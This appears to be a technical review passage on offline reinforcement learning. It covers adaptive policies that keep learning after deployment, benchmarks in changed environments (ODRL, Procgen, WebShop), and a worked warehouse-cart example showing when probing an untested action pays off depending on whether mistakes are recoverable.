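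The total return alone does not show whether a policy improved across episodes. Over three episodes, a static policy that scores 80 each time totals 240, while one that scores 60, 80 and 95 totals 235. Ni, Jain and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the return of each episode. They also call for datasets in which good actions are rare or missing, and for tests both in environments that match the data and in environments that have changed.

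NEUBAY and MAPLE would need different training to do well on this measure, because neither trains its policy to carry memory from one episode to the next. RL² does, but it trained its agents on two episodes at a time, and they stopped improving after the second.

### The argument for preparing a policy to learn

The proposal is part of a broader argument by Ni, Jain and colleagues that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. The policy needs a memory so that new observations affect its decisions. It should also explore, by keeping more than a negligible probability on promising untested actions, and correct itself when one turns out badly. They call such a policy an adaptive policy prior. After deployment, it can adapt through its memory, by planning, or by updating its weights.

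Part of the case for adaptive policies is that static policies cope badly with unfamiliar situations. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline methods often fall short because their policies generalise poorly to states at test time that the training data did not cover, rather than because they choose badly in familiar states. Training on suboptimal data with wide coverage helped, as did improving the policy at test time. This supports preparing a policy for unfamiliar states, but it does not show that the policy should seek them out.

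Ni, Jain and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that caution should come first because offline value estimates are unreliable. They reply that long rollouts can also control overestimation, and that a policy can be moderately cautious and still adapt. The evidence for long rollouts comes from NEUBAY. However, adding a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on Hopper medium, so this reply is stronger for some datasets than for others.

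Others would use offline training only to provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later online training. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept this where interaction is plentiful, but argue that where it is scarce, a policy that has almost stopped taking an action may never rediscover it. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning on language models often changes how often existing behaviours occur but does not reliably find new ones.

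A third view is that offline methods already adapt, since some use recent history, plan ahead, or combine parts of different recordings into a new route. The objection is that these methods mostly stay within recorded behaviour and are not trained to seek information or correct mistakes.

The argument applies both to gaps in the data and to environments that change after the data was collected. Training on an ensemble addresses only the gaps, because every model in the ensemble is fitted to the old data.

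### Benchmarks that change the environment

Two benchmarks test policies in changed environments. One, *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), changes the robot or its surroundings but keeps the task the same. Some of its tasks scale friction or gravity to between a tenth and five times its original value, limit how far joints can move, or resize limbs. Others alter the walls of a maze or the fingers of a robot hand.

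The agent gets plenty of data from the original environment and a little from the changed one. The data from the changed environment can be 100,000 steps of practice (equal to 100 full D4RL episodes) or a recording of 5,000 steps for the robots and the hand. The methods train on this data, so the benchmark measures how efficiently they retrain, not whether an already trained policy can work out what has changed.

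No method did best on every task. The best method on walking robots failed on the mazes and the hand, and no method achieved meaningful returns in the mazes. A standard algorithm trained on mixed data from the two environments did surprisingly well on many tasks. Lyu and colleagues compared performance before and after the change on two tasks. Some methods did well in the original environment and badly in the changed one, while another did the reverse. High D4RL scores therefore don't guarantee that a policy will cope with different physics.

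In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) gave the agent no data from the test environments. They recorded play on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested the agent on 100 new levels. They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find products matching written instructions, and tested the agent on 500 new instructions. For both, they chose settings on a separate validation set, which avoids the tuning problem in D4RL.

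Mediratta and colleagues found that behaviour cloning beat the offline reinforcement learning methods they tested on new Procgen levels, even when half the data came from a player only half as good as the expert. When they trained and tested on a single level with such mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat behaviour cloning on most games. An advantage measured in one environment can therefore disappear when there are many. Performance on new levels improved with more varied data, but not with more data of the same variety.

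Two of the methods were transformers that take past steps as input. They did better than the offline reinforcement learning methods on the training levels, but about the same or slightly worse on new ones. Memory does not produce adaptation if training only rewards copying or predicting recorded actions. The comparison does not show whether a method trained to adapt across an ensemble would do better, because it included none. The closest evidence is APE-V's modest lead over a single value function on new Procgen mazes.

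### Mistakes the agent can and cannot undo

Even a policy that adapts perfectly should not always probe. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues implies that probing is less worthwhile when mistakes are harmful or lead to low-value states, and how much less depends on whether the agent can recover from them.

Suppose the warehouse cart has K deliveries left. Driving slowly earns 4 points per delivery. Driving fast earns 10 if the brakes grip, but if they slip, the cart hits a shelf and loses 20 points. The agent believes the brakes grip with probability q, has no safe way to test them, and does not discount later deliveries.

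In one warehouse, the cart survives a crash and can drive slowly from then on. Trying the fast speed gains 6 points on every delivery if the brakes grip, and loses 24 points once if they slip. It is worthwhile when

6Kq > 24(1 − q), so q > 4 / (K + 4)

In another warehouse, a crash destroys the cart. It then also loses the 4 points it would have earned on each remaining delivery, for a total loss of 20 + 4K. Trying is worthwhile when

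6Kq > (20 + 4K)(1 − q), so q > (4K + 20) / (10K + 20)

The table shows how probable gripping brakes must be before the cart should try them:

| Deliveries left | The cart survives a crash | A crash destroys the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 40% |

With 100 deliveries left and q = 30%, always driving slowly earns 400 points. If the cart can survive a crash, trying the fast speed averages 563 points, so a Bayesian agent tries it. If a crash would destroy the cart, trying the fast speed averages 286 points, so an agent with the same beliefs always drives slowly. It needs no separate penalty for uncertainty because the expected return already includes the lost deliveries. A risk-averse objective would raise both thresholds.

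A longer deployment makes a recoverable mistake almost negligible, because the cart bears the loss only once but benefits from a good result on every later delivery. If the mistake is unrecoverable, each extra delivery increases both what the cart could lose and what it could gain, so the threshold never falls below 40%, the ratio of the safe reward to the best one.

Giving every untested action a small probability would be dangerous in the second warehouse. A cart that drives fast on a random 1% of deliveries has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 deliveries. Exploration there has to depend on the consequences of a failure.

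The answer changes again if the cart can test its brakes safely. If it loses 1 point by checking them on a clear stretch of floor, then with q = 30% it averages 579 points over 100 deliveries, even if a crash would destroy it. The test would be worthwhile with q as low as 0.2%. But the agent has to be right that the test is safe, and it may have to rely on its learned models to judge that too.

Whether a policy can recover from a mistake also depends on how researchers run the test. A fall ends Hopper's episode, so Hopper cannot recover from it in a single-episode test. If the test runs for several episodes and the policy keeps its memory between them, it loses only the rest of one episode. LocoFormer's two-legged robot could learn from its first fall only because the fall did not break it.

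### How much there is to gain

There is less to gain from probing when the logged data already show a good method. Suppose the logs come from skilled drivers whose usual method earns 9 points per delivery, and the fast speed still earns 10 if the brakes grip. With 100 deliveries left, the probability of grip needed to justify trying the fast speed rises from 3.8% to 22% if the cart survives a crash, and from 41% to 90% if it does not.

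The actions that skilled people avoid can also be informative. If experienced drivers never exceed 2 m/s, they may know that the brakes slip at higher speeds, whereas random behaviour gives no such hint. The usual posterior doesn't include this evidence, because it depends only on how well each model predicts the outcomes of the recorded actions, not on why someone chose them. An ensemble trained on expert data may therefore make an untested action look more promising than it is.

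Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for data that are of low quality or have moderate coverage, when the agent can adapt during use. For safety-critical uses, they suggest adding an uncertainty penalty. Low-quality data are more likely to have missed a better action, but models trained on them can be too inaccurate for the policy to learn which untested actions to try. On the random D4RL data, NEUBAY did no better than VIPO, a pessimistic method.
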